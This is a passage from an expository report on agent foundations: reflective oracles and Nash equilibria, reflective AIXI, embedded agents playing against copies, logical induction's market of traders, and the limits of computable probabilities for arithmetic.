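The program that contradicts the oracle also illustrates the existence proof. For each guess at $q$, the rules allow certain values in reply. If the guess is below 1/2, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so the rules require $q = 1$. If the guess is above 1/2, they require $q = 0$. At exactly 1/2, they allow anything from 0 to 1. A graph of allowed replies against guesses therefore has a horizontal line at height 1, a horizontal line at height 0, and a vertical line at 1/2 that joins them. An oracle is consistent if the reply equals the guess, so it must lie on the graph's diagonal. The diagonal crosses the vertical line halfway up, at $q = 1/2$. If the oracle couldn't randomize, the vertical line would be missing and the diagonal would pass between the horizontal lines without meeting either.

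The full proof does this for every program and every question at once. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a table that lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question and the probability that each program outputs 1. Each table has a set of permitted revisions. The rules above fix the entry for each question, except where a program's probability exactly equals the threshold. Each program's entry must agree with the entries for the states it could reach after one more step of computation. For example, if its next step is a coin toss, its entry is the average of the entries for the two states that could follow.

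The average of any two permitted revisions of a table is also permitted. If a sequence of tables and a matching sequence of their permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit table. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem therefore guarantees that some table is a permitted revision of itself. The answers in that table form a reflective oracle.

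This proof doesn't show how to find such an oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues give a method for finding its answers to a finite set of questions, provided each program queries the oracle at most $B$ times, using only questions from that set. They turn $n$ questions into a finite game with $n(2B+1)$ players, and any Nash equilibrium of the game gives suitable answers. The program that does the opposite of the oracle's answer needs a game with three players.

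### Players who consult the same oracle

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anyone. If the actions have expected utilities $u_1$ and $u_0$ between 0 and 1, it asks whether a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1 - u_0 + 1}{2}$$

does so more than half the time. The answer is 1 if action 1 is better and 0 if action 0 is better. If they are equally good, the oracle may randomize, which does no harm because either action will do.

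In matching pennies, suppose Bob plays heads with probability $b$. Ann wins with probability $b$ if she plays heads and $1-b$ if she plays tails, so the program she asks about outputs 1 with probability $b$, and her question is whether Bob is more likely to play heads. Bob's question is whether Ann is more likely to play tails. If $b$ were above 1/2, Ann would always play heads, so Bob would always play tails and $b$ would be 0. If $b$ were below 1/2, Ann would always play tails, so Bob would always play heads and $b$ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so $b$ is 1/2, and the same reasoning applies to Ann. Both players therefore play heads with probability 1/2, although each only tries to pick the better action.

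Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle obeys its rules on the questions they ask. The agents do not need a separate list of players, because other agents are part of the program that describes the world.

They also prove that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle produces it, which reveals a weakness in the solution. Suppose Ann and Bob are walking towards each other in a corridor, and they pass safely if both step to their own left or both step to their own right. One reflective oracle sends them both left and another sends them both right. If Ann consulted the first and Bob the second, they would collide. The theorems assume that everyone consults the same oracle, so the oracle already determines which equilibrium they play, whereas real agents would have to learn this about each other or agree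 on it.

### Bayesian agents of equal power

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class of environments. Their agent's list contains every environment that a program can produce with coin flips and access to the oracle. The weighted average over this list is also on the list. So is any environment that combines a computable game with other agents that choose optimally under such an average, because those agents can compare their actions by asking the oracle a single question. AIXI cannot compare its actions this way, so its own behaviour is missing from its list. The new agents are often called reflective AIXI, and each has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents just as powerful.

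The agents must sometimes choose actions at random. Leike and colleagues note that every environment on the list has a deterministic optimal policy, but that programs with the oracle typically can't compute it. This fits the 21-round argument, since two deterministic optimal players on each other's lists would recreate the contradiction.

They also showed that one reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can produce guesses at its answers that eventually converge. The program goes through all questions in order. At stage $k$ it picks rough answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs involved for $k$ steps, and checks whether anything has broken the rules so far. If it gets stuck, it goes back and tries different answers. Each stage has only finitely many options, so every answer eventually settles. But nobody can tell when the guesses are close to their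 final values, so limit-computability does not give a usable method for an agent with a deadline.

Even a grain of truth may not lead to good play if the agents don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents, Ann and Bob, who play matching pennies without knowing it. Ann repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and Bob always plays heads. Bob wins only a third of the time, though he could win every round if he learned Ann's pattern. But if his prior gives a high enough probability to a world where any departure from "always heads" brings zero reward forever, he will never try anything else. A similar prior keeps Ann from switching to heads every time. Both agents include the true environment among their hypotheses, but their play never approaches an equilibrium.

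Thompson sampling avoids this problem. An agent that uses it picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. If all the agents in a computable game do this, the probability that each is playing within any chosen margin of its best response tends to 1. The agents don't learn what would happen in situations that never arise, so their plans for those situations may still be poor.

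In 2025 Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor published a longer treatment, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. It gives fuller proofs for unknown games and extends reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. The 2016 paper concentrated on Thompson sampling and, according to the 2025 paper, did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerned ordinary Bayesian players who know the game but not each other's strategies. The 2025 paper proves that such players converge to approximate Nash equilibria in repeated games. The same machinery supplies the list of policies that Self-AIXI needed.

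### Hypotheses that include the agent

In all of this work on Bayesian agents, an agent's hypotheses describe its surroundings, and the agent itself appears only as other agents see it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from a team mostly at Google, replaces these environments with what it calls universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts, as the hypotheses of joint AIXI do. The agent gives each universe a weight $w$ and averages over them all. With $h$ for the history so far, the average yields two predictions:

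$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)$$

$$\rho(e \mid h a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h a)\,\lambda(e \mid h a)$$

The first line is the self-model, which predicts the agent's next action $a$. The second is the environment model, which predicts the percept $e$ that follows. The weights in the second line already take the action into account. The agent's own action is therefore evidence about its universe, as it is for joint AIXI, and here that includes evidence about the other agents in that universe.

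An embedded agent chooses the policy that does best according to its environment model. It can ignore its self-model if it plans all its later actions. It can also plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and use the self-model to predict what it will do after that.

### Playing against a copy

The difference between the two kinds of agent shows up most clearly in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The agent receives:

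| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 3 | 1 |

An agent that keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the copy assigns the same probability $c$ to the copy cooperating, whichever action the agent itself takes. Cooperating is then worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $3c + (1-c) = 2c + 1$, which is always 1 more, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1.

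Suppose an embedded agent is only fairly sure that its opponent resembles it. It considers four universes, giving a weight of 0.45 to each of the two in which both players make the same choice and 0.05 to each of the two in which they choose differently. If the agent cooperates, it rules out the universes in which it defects, and the probability that the opponent cooperates becomes 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Cooperating is therefore worth $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. If it defects, the opponent defects with probability 0.9, so defecting is worth $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$. The agent therefore cooperates. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever it thought the probability of a matching choice was above 3/4. Against an exact copy that probability is 1, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

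The agent's choice does not influence the opponent's in any of these universes. The two choices are linked through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it inhabits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* measures this link by comparing the weight of a universe with the product of the weights of its two parts. For a universe where both cooperate, this gives $\log_2(0.45 / (0.5 \times 0.5))$, or about 0.85 bits. The bound on prediction loss improves by the same amount, from 2 bits for an agent that keeps its beliefs about the two parts separate to 1.15 bits for one that links them.

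A Solomonoff prior always contains links of this kind. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents takes about 2,000, but describing two copies of the same agent takes only 1,000 plus a short instruction to use the same program twice. The prior therefore strongly favours a universe with two copies over one with two unrelated agents, before the agent has seen any evidence that it has a copy.

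### What the convergence theorem requires

If the agent's mixture gives the true universe a positive weight, then with probability one, the largest difference between the agent's probability for any future event and the true probability shrinks to zero as the history grows. This covers the agent's own future actions as well as its percepts, and it holds even if the environment keeps changing. For agents that plan with the environment model, the theorem also requires the mixture to give every possible history a positive probability. Otherwise the agent couldn't predict what would follow an action it was certain not to take.

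The main assumption is hard to meet because the true universe contains the agent, whose policy depends on its prior. The paper shows that reflective oracles solve this problem for embedded agents too. It also proves that there is an alternative, the reflective universal inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same inductor. Both constructions are idealized and uncomputable.

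When several embedded agents satisfy the assumption, they converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium". Each agent does as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents, and its predictions nearly match what happens. For example, two agents may settle into cooperating forever because each believes that if it defected, the other would too. They correctly predict continued cooperation, but since neither ever defects, neither finds out whether its belief about defection is true.

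Kalai and Lehrer's players can also hold untested beliefs of this kind, but in repeated games these beliefs make no difference to how they play, because the same course of play always arises in some Nash equilibrium too. Embedded agents have no such general guarantee, and reach an "embedded equilibrium", which is optimal given the real similarities between them, only under additional conditions.

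### Treating one's own choice as evidence

Decision theorists disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma. Evidential decision theory, which joint AIXI follows, recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes, so it recommends defecting. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built use causal decision theory. They work out what would happen if their own output changed and everything else stayed the same, so they would defect against a copy.

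Causal theorists can take account of the evidence that an agent's own choice provides. Fallenstein and colleagues describe a test, due to Joyce and Gibbard, which an action passes if it would still have the best consequences once the agent had learned that it was going to take that action. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, heads and tails both fail the test, but tossing a coin passes. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, cooperating fails because an agent that learned it was about to cooperate would conclude that its copy was cooperating too, and would then get 3 by defecting instead of 2. Defecting passes because it gives 1 instead of 0 against a defecting copy.

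*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives two reasons for choosing the evidential theory. It allows forms of cooperation that the causal theory rules out, and it suits current AI models, which estimate what tends to follow what and don't easily represent interventions. Neither reason settles the dispute. A causal theorist can agree that pairs of cooperators score higher and still say that defecting is rational, because the copy's choice does not depend causally on the agent's, and defecting adds 1 to the agent's score whatever the copy does. The best evidential reply is that two identical deterministic programs in identical situations can't choose differently, so the outcomes where the agent scores 3 or 0 aren't available.

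That reply is strong for exact copies but gets weaker the less the agents resemble each other. As noted in the paper, its measure of similarity picks up any link between the agent and its environment in the prior, including links unrelated to real similarity. An agent whose prior happened to tie its own cooperation to a stranger's would cooperate in a single round, and would get 0 if the stranger defected.

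Experience may not fully correct such a prior either. Suppose that after many rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent is 99.8% sure it will cooperate again. Its estimate of what would happen if it defected depends entirely on the universes that make up the other 0.2%. If its partner also defects in most of those universes, weighted by probability, the agent keeps cooperating. Its reason for not defecting then comes from hypotheses it thinks are almost certainly false.

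## Probabilities for sentences nobody has proved

So far, the agents in this report have had unlimited computing power or an oracle, so an agent with the right hypothesis could usually work out what that hypothesis predicted. A real agent often can't, which leaves it uncertain even about questions it needs no further observations to answer. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digit is fixed, and anyone with a computer can find it. But a person who has to price the ticket on the spot should value it at about 10 cents, because there are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour any of them.

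*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes this logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, such as not knowing how a coin landed. Thinking can reduce logical uncertainty but not empirical uncertainty. Slides for a talk on the paper compare a roll of a ten-sided die with the tenth digit of √10. The probability of rolling a 7 stays at 10% however long someone thinks, while the probability that the digit is a 7 might be 10% after a minute, 1% after a day and 0 in the end.

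### Why ordinary probability theory leaves no room for 10%

If A implies B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. In logic, A implies B unless A is true and B is false. So if the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning gives the claim that it is a 7 a probability of 0. A perfect Bayesian therefore cannot give the claim a probability of 10% in either case. The statistician I. J. Good recognized this problem in 1950. Philosophers use the term logical omniscience for the assumption behind it, that the agent already knows everything that follows from what it believes.

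A well-known argument for the laws of probability has the same flaw. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for whoever accepts it, and Ramsey and de Finetti argued that a rational person's probabilities rule out such bets. But if the digit is a 7, someone who sells the π ticket for 10 cents is certain to lose 90 cents, and a bookmaker who has computed the digit knows this. By that standard, a person must be logically omniscient to be rational.

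One repair is to require B to be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle what the probabilities should be before anyone finds the proof, which is when an agent needs them.

### No program can compute coherent probabilities for arithmetic

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that logical omniscience is unachievable even for arithmetic. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a system of inductive reasoning with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that people could actually work out. The paper takes the language of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, as the minimum. It calls a probability function deductively closed if it gives every theorem a probability of 1 and if, whenever the axioms prove that two sentences can't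 both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. No program can compute such a function, and the proof works by assuming that one could and deriving a contradiction.

1. Go through all the sentences of arithmetic in order, starting with an empty list.
2. For each sentence, add either the sentence or its negation to the list, choosing one that has a positive probability together with everything already there. At least one of them must. A program can find it by computing both probabilities to more and more decimal places until one is clearly above zero.
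3. Every finite part of the list then has a positive probability, so the axioms can't refute it. The finished list is consistent and settles every question in arithmetic.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem says that no program can produce such a list, so no program can compute the probabilities.

An older framework (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) is even more demanding, since it gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, provable or not. No formula of arithmetic can define these probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth, which Tarski proved impossible.

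Mercier and colleagues trace the trouble to a seemingly harmless condition on how a reasoner generalizes from examples. It requires the probability that at least one number has a property to be the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability that at least one of the first $n$ numbers has it. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The axioms prove each true case, so each has a probability of 1. If all the cases are true, the condition forces the conjecture's probability to be 1 as well, and if one is false, the conjecture gets 0. The same argument extends step by step to more complicated sentences, until every true sentence of arithmetic has a probability of 1 and every false one has a probability of 0.

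Without this condition, some deductively closed functions are limit-computable, as the reflective oracle in the last section is. Mercier and colleagues build one by going through the sentences and accepting each unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. They then average several such functions, so that some sentences get intermediate probabilities. But as with the oracle, nobody can tell at any stage how close the current guess is, or even whether it is too high or too low. They conclude that, for finite beings, these functions are no more useful than ones that arithmetic cannot define.

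### Updating on theorems one at a time

An agent could instead start with a computable prior that encodes little arithmetic and apply Bayes' rule whenever someone proves a theorem, but its probabilities might then never converge.

Suppose the agent gives an unsettled sentence A a probability of 1/2. B is a theorem that nobody has proved yet, and the agent gives it 1/2 too, independently of A. Someone now proves "if A, then B". This rules out only the case where A is true and B is false, which had a probability of 1/4, so the probability of A falls from 1/2 to 1/3. But B is true whether or not A is, so the proof was no evidence against A. If C is another such theorem, a proof of "if not A, then C" then moves the probability of A back up to 1/2.

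Each proof of the first kind halves the odds on A and each proof of the second kind doubles them, much as tails and heads did for the agent that had left the fair coin off its list. A later proof of B cancels B's effect, but new implications may have replaced it by then. If the supply of unfamiliar theorems is unlimited, the order of the proofs can make the agent's probability for A swing back and forth forever.

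The agent's probability for A is a ratio:

$$P(A \mid T_n) = \frac{P(A \wedge T_n)}{P(T_n)}$$

where $T_n$ is the conjunction of the first $n$ theorems proved. The top and the bottom can only fall as $n$ grows. If the bottom levelled off above zero, the ratio would settle down. In the example, a proof that lowers A from 1/2 to 1/3 and one that raises it back together halve the bottom, so it shrinks towards zero and nothing holds the ratio in place. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that a Solomonoff-style prior has this weakness when it conditions on the axioms of Peano arithmetic one after another. The probability it gives to all the axioms so far must shrink to zero, so its conditional probabilities may misbehave.

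### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats an agent's probabilities as prices in a market and requires that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from errors in the prices. It doesn't require the probabilities to be coherent on any particular day.

The deductive process slowly produces proved sentences. By day $n$ it has produced a finite set $D_n$, which only grows. In the standard example, $D_n$ is the set of all theorems of Peano arithmetic with proofs of at most $n$ characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the process to mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to an official database.

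On each day n, the market gives each sentence φ a price $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi)$ between 0 and 1. A share in φ is worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10%.

A trader is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell. Its orders can depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't make an order jump. It must compute its strategy in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day $n$ stays below some fixed power of $n$. A trader limited to $n^3$ steps has a thousand steps on day 10 and a million on day 100.

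To say when a trader exploits the market, the theory has to value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. It does this with worlds. A world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects "and", "or" and "not", and it is plausible on day $n$ if it makes everything in $D_n$ true. Many plausible worlds are mathematically impossible, but the deductive process hasn't yet ruled them out. A trader $T$ exploits the market if the set of values

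$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \leq n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\right\}$$

has a lower bound but no upper bound. Here $T_i$ is the trade on day $i$, including the cash paid or received, and $\mathbb{W}(\ldots)$ is what the trader's whole position is worth if $\mathbb{W}$ is the real world. In other words, the trader can lose only a limited amount and can gain without limit.

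Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader's largest plausible loss is \$4.50, on day 9. By day 100 the trader has paid \$50 for shares worth \$100, and it keeps gaining 50 cents a day.

A trader can also profit from sentences that never get a proof. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but can't prove either one, and a trader spends \$5 on ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. Once "φ or ψ" is proved, the shares are worth at least \$10 in every plausible world.

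A market is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. This weakens the Dutch book standard. The π ticket seller can lose 90 cents to someone who has computed the digit and still be reasonable, as long as no polynomial-time trader can keep winning money from her without limit.

Mercier and colleagues end by asking for a computable probability function that learns logic, and suggest studying probabilities over "impossible worlds", which need not be consistent. They don't cite logical induction, which already evaluates its traders using worlds of this kind.

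### A trader that buys sevens

In one example, each sentence in a sequence claims that a particular digit of π is a 7. The positions of the digits grow so fast that the deductive process can't settle sentence $n$ until long after day $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, for which even the fourth position is too large to write out. The example also requires that a tenth of these digits be 7s, and that no polynomial-time strategy can select a group of them with a different proportion of 7s. Nobody has proved that π meets these conditions, but it seems very likely.

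Suppose the market prices each sentence at 4 cents on its day. A trader buys 25 shares, one per sentence, for a dollar, waits until the deductive process has settled all 25, and repeats. Each round costs \$1 and pays \$2.50 on average, so after 100 rounds the trader has made about \$150. It may lose money in the early rounds, but because the proportion of 7s among its purchases tends to 10%, its gains grow without limit while its total losses stay bounded. The trader therefore exploits the market, so a market that keeps charging 4 cents is not a logical inductor.

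The trader has to wait because the proofs fall further and further behind, so if it bought a share every day, it would hold more and more unsettled shares. In some plausible worlds all of those shares are worthless, so its worst-case loss would grow without limit. The trader would then not count as exploiting the market, even though its bets were good.

The trader can't have a sharp cut-off price, because its orders must vary continuously with the price. It could buy a full share at 8 cents or less, nothing at 9 cents or more, and a fraction in between, such as half a share at 8.5 cents. If the price fell below 8 cents infinitely often, this trader would make unlimited money, so in a logical inductor the price must eventually stay above 8 cents. The same argument works for a cut-off just under 10 cents, and for a trader that sells when the price is just above 10 cents. The price of sentence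 $n$ on day $n$ therefore tends to 10 cents. When a proof later settles the sentence, its price goes to 0 or 100 cents.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that satisfies this definition for any deductive process. It starts from a way of setting prices against a single trader.

The algorithm has to set the day's prices to account for the trader's orders, which themselves depend on those prices. Suppose χ is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above would profit at every price. This is impossible because the trader's orders must change continuously with the price, so if it buys at one price and sells at another, there is a price in between at which it does neither.

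With many sentences, the algorithm relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a simpler relative of the theorem behind reflective oracles. Given any list of prices for the sentences the trader deals in, we can raise each price by the number of shares the trader would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some list of prices unchanged. For example, if a trader buys $10 \times (0.1 - p)$ shares of one sentence at price $p$, it buys 0.6 shares at 4 cents and sells half a share at 15 cents, and the price stays the same only at 10 cents.

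At the unchanged prices, the trader either leaves a sentence alone, buys it for a dollar, or sells it for nothing. It can't profit from any of these, whether the sentence is true or false. The algorithm finds rational prices close enough to these prices that the trader can gain at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day $n$, so its total gain never exceeds a dollar.

The algorithm then combines all the polynomial-time traders into one, considering more of them each day. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of \$1, \$2, \$3 and so on, and scales back any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget in some plausible world. The combined trader is a weighted sum of these copies, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total possible loss finite.

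Suppose some polynomial-time trader could exploit the market. Its worst loss is finite, so one of its copies has a budget large enough never to restrict its trades. That copy gains without limit, while all the others together can lose only a fixed amount, so the combined trader also gains without limit. But the algorithm sets prices that prevent this, so no polynomial-time trader can exploit the market.

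Garrabrant and colleagues call their approach Solomonoff-style. The traders correspond to Solomonoff's programs, and their weighted budgets correspond to the prior. Unlike a Solomonoff program, which must predict every bit, a trader can limit its bets to the few sentences its strategy handles well.

### What the prices learn

All the other results follow from the criterion, and the proofs usually describe a trader that would get rich if the result failed. For example, the price of every sentence converges, because otherwise a trader could keep buying the sentence when its price was low and selling it when its price was high. The limiting prices are also coherent, meaning that they give every theorem a probability of 1 and every refutable sentence 0, and obey the laws of probability on sentences that the axioms can't settle. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem above, because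 the daily prices are computable but become coherent only in the limit, which is not computable.

A logical inductor can learn patterns before the proofs arrive. This matters more than coherence in the limit, since a program that only waited for proofs could eventually give every theorem a probability of 1. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms can't prove this in general. Running the program still proves it for each input. If the run for input $n$ takes $2^n$ days, the proof for input 30 arrives after about a billion days. Yet the probability that the inductor gives on day $n$ to "the output for input $n$ is 0, 1 or 2" tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy checking the claims that Ramanujan produced without proof. After enough of them had turned out to be right, Hardy could trust the later ones without waiting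 to verify them.

The prices also come to reflect how sentences constrain each other. If exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true, their prices eventually add up to about 1, even when nobody can tell which is true. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually add up to about 3. If new information then raises one of the seven prices, the others have to fall to keep the total near 3.

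Calibration is harder to guarantee. Among sentences given a probability of about 80%, about 80% are true in the long run if that proportion converges, but it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where every sentence in a block is true if one distant digit of π is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who can't predict these digits should give each new sentence 50%. But if a block of a billion sentences turns out to be true, nearly all the sentences she has given 50% so far will be true, and a later block can reverse this. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the average error keeps returning close to zero. The average error does tend to zero if the answer to each prediction arrives before the next prediction is due.

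If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price also converges to something strictly between zero and one dollar. Suppose the axioms can't refute φ, but its price falls towards zero. A trader can buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on. It never spends more than a dollar in total, but it collects an unlimited number of shares, each worth a dollar in some plausible world. So the price of φ must converge to something above zero.

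A stronger version of this result covers infinite lists of axioms and removes the problem with updating on theorems. If such a list is consistent with the axioms the inductor already has, the limiting prices give a positive probability to all the axioms on the list being true together. The agent can then condition on them one after another, and the result is again a logical inductor, whose prices converge. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, add that logical inductors perform "universal empirical induction given enough time to think". If the sentences describe a sequence of observed bits, the limiting prices do at least as well as Solomonoff's predictor, up to a constant factor.

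### Prices for sentences about prices

A logical inductor is a program, and arithmetic can describe programs, so some of the sentences in the market are about the market's own prices. The inductor learns about itself the same way it learns about any other long computation, so it needs no separate self-model. By contrast, AIXI and Soares's time-limited predictor had no hypotheses about themselves.

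One example is the sentence "today's price of φ is between 60 and 80 cents". Traders can respond to today's prices, so they can profit if the market misprices such sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the market eventually prices these sentences near 1 when they are true and near 0 when they are false, except when φ's price is within a shrinking margin of either end point.

Suppose there is a sentence for each day that is true exactly when its own price that day is below 80 cents. Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly below 80 cents, because it would be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above, because it would be false. The price therefore converges to 80 cents. Each day's sentence is still either true or false, but its price is too close to 80 cents for continuous traders to exploit the difference. Under any efficient test, the price appears to fall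 just below 80 cents about 80% of the time.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that at 10 o'clock tomorrow you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Becoming confident that the claim is true pushes your probability above 80%, which makes it false, and becoming confident that it is false pushes your probability back below 80%, which makes it true. You end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show a probability below it. A reflective oracle avoids the same kind of contradiction by answering at random.

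Logical inductors also come to trust their future probabilities. The probability an inductor gives a sentence today tends to equal the probability it expects to give it later. Once it has learned how its probabilities work, it won't give a sentence 30% today while expecting to give it 60% tomorrow. Roughly, conditional on its later giving a sentence more than 95%, it gives the sentence at least 95% now.

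The inductor can trust its future self in general and still recognize a sentence that its future self is bound to get wrong. Let φ be true exactly when its price on some future day is below 50 cents. If the inductor assumes that the future price will be exactly 50 cents, it gives φ a probability near 0, because φ would then be false. If it assumes only that the price will be extremely close to 50 cents, it gives φ a probability of about 50%.

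Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic doesn't become certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent either, and the probability it assigns to that sentence converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But for any computable function $f$, however fast it grows, the probability it assigns on day $n$ to "no proof of a contradiction has $f(n)$ symbols or fewer" tends to 1. Similarly, the inductor may never become certain that a program that never stops will run forever, but the probability it assigns on day $n$ to the program stopping within $f(n)$ steps tends to 0.

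### What the theorems leave out

An inductor eventually learns to give each possible digit of π a probability of 10%, but the criterion puts no limit on how long this takes, and the same is true of the other results. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or on each of the first billion days, and all the theorems would still hold. Mercier and colleagues' complaint about limit-computable probabilities therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because once an inductor has learned a pattern, it gets the probabilities right long before the proofs are found.

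The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Each day it searches for prices that hold up against a growing number of traders at once, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It can't prioritize the questions that matter for a decision, so an agent that needed to know whether a bridge would hold would have to wait while the algorithm also priced sentences about digits of π.

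For an embedded agent, the most serious gap concerns its own actions. People can answer questions about impossible situations. A mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false might reply that some elliptic curves wouldn't be modular, and not that anything at all would follow. An agent that is a deterministic program faces such questions whenever it makes a choice. If its program outputs "right", then the statement that it outputs "left" is mathematically false, but the agent still needs to know what would happen if it went left.

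Conditional prices can be unreliable guides to what an action would lead to when the agent is very unlikely to take it. Suppose "I go left" costs a hundredth of a cent, because the inductor has nearly worked out that the agent will go right. The price of "I go left and get the reward" can then be anything from zero to a hundredth of a cent, so the probability of the reward given going left can be anything from 0 to 1. A trader who corrected an error in that price would earn at most a hundredth of a cent per share. The agents at the end of the last section had similar difficulty working out what would happen if they defected. Garrabrant and colleagues call logical inductors' handling of impossible suppositions "interesting but unclear".

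### Predicting a program, choosing an action, weighing an argument

Levine shows where graded probabilities would help two programs that can read each other's source code. FairBot is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove, in Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each seems to need a proof about the other before it can cooperate. They cooperate anyway, because of a theorem proved by Martin Löb: if the axioms prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true", they also prove φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". The axioms can prove that if φ had a proof, each program would find it and cooperate, making φ true. So by Löb's theorem the axioms prove φ, and both programs cooperate.

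FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A version that searches only proofs up to a fixed length therefore defects when the shortest such proof is longer, even if the opponent's cooperation seems obvious. Levine asks, as an open problem, how long the proofs must be for two such programs to cooperate. He suggests that an agent facing an unfamiliar program could use logical induction to assign a probability to its cooperating before any proof is available, though the agent would still have to decide how to act on that probability.

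In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) start from decisions. Their agent faces an endless series of choices, such as whether to take 5 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if some distant digit of π is a 7. Instead of traders, it has hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must keep testing hypotheses that promise more than it expects to get, and follow those that keep their promises. A hypothesis that recommends the ticket and promises 9 cents on average will keep its promise, so the agent learns to prefer the ticket to the 5 cents. The agent learns only from the rewards of the options it takes, so it needs no theory of what an impossible choice would have brought. But it has to try options to learn about them, so the theory is less suited to a choice that comes only once.

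Heuristic estimators, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), would suit a single question better. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by assuming that two things are independent until they find a reason not to. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If the primality of $n$ and of $n + 2$ were independent, both would be prime for about one $n$ in 191. But if $n$ is odd, so is $n + 2$, and correcting for this and for divisibility by other small primes raises the estimate to about one in 145. A heuristic estimator would take a question and a list of arguments like these, return an estimate, and revise it as new arguments came in.

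A logical inductor could reach the same figure, but only from a long record of similar sentences, and the probability it assigned wouldn't show which considerations had led to it. However, nobody had a satisfactory heuristic estimator. Christiano and colleagues listed properties a good estimator should have, found that no existing candidate had them all, and left open whether any estimator could accept the sound arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones.

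## A gas and its temperature: when a high-level concept is well defined

An agent's size limits how detailed its beliefs can be. A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, so an agent that had to store the position and speed of each one could not represent even one room. An agent can store the air's temperature and pressure instead. A high-level model describes the world using a few variables like these, or in terms of things like tables and people, and leaves out nearly all the detail.

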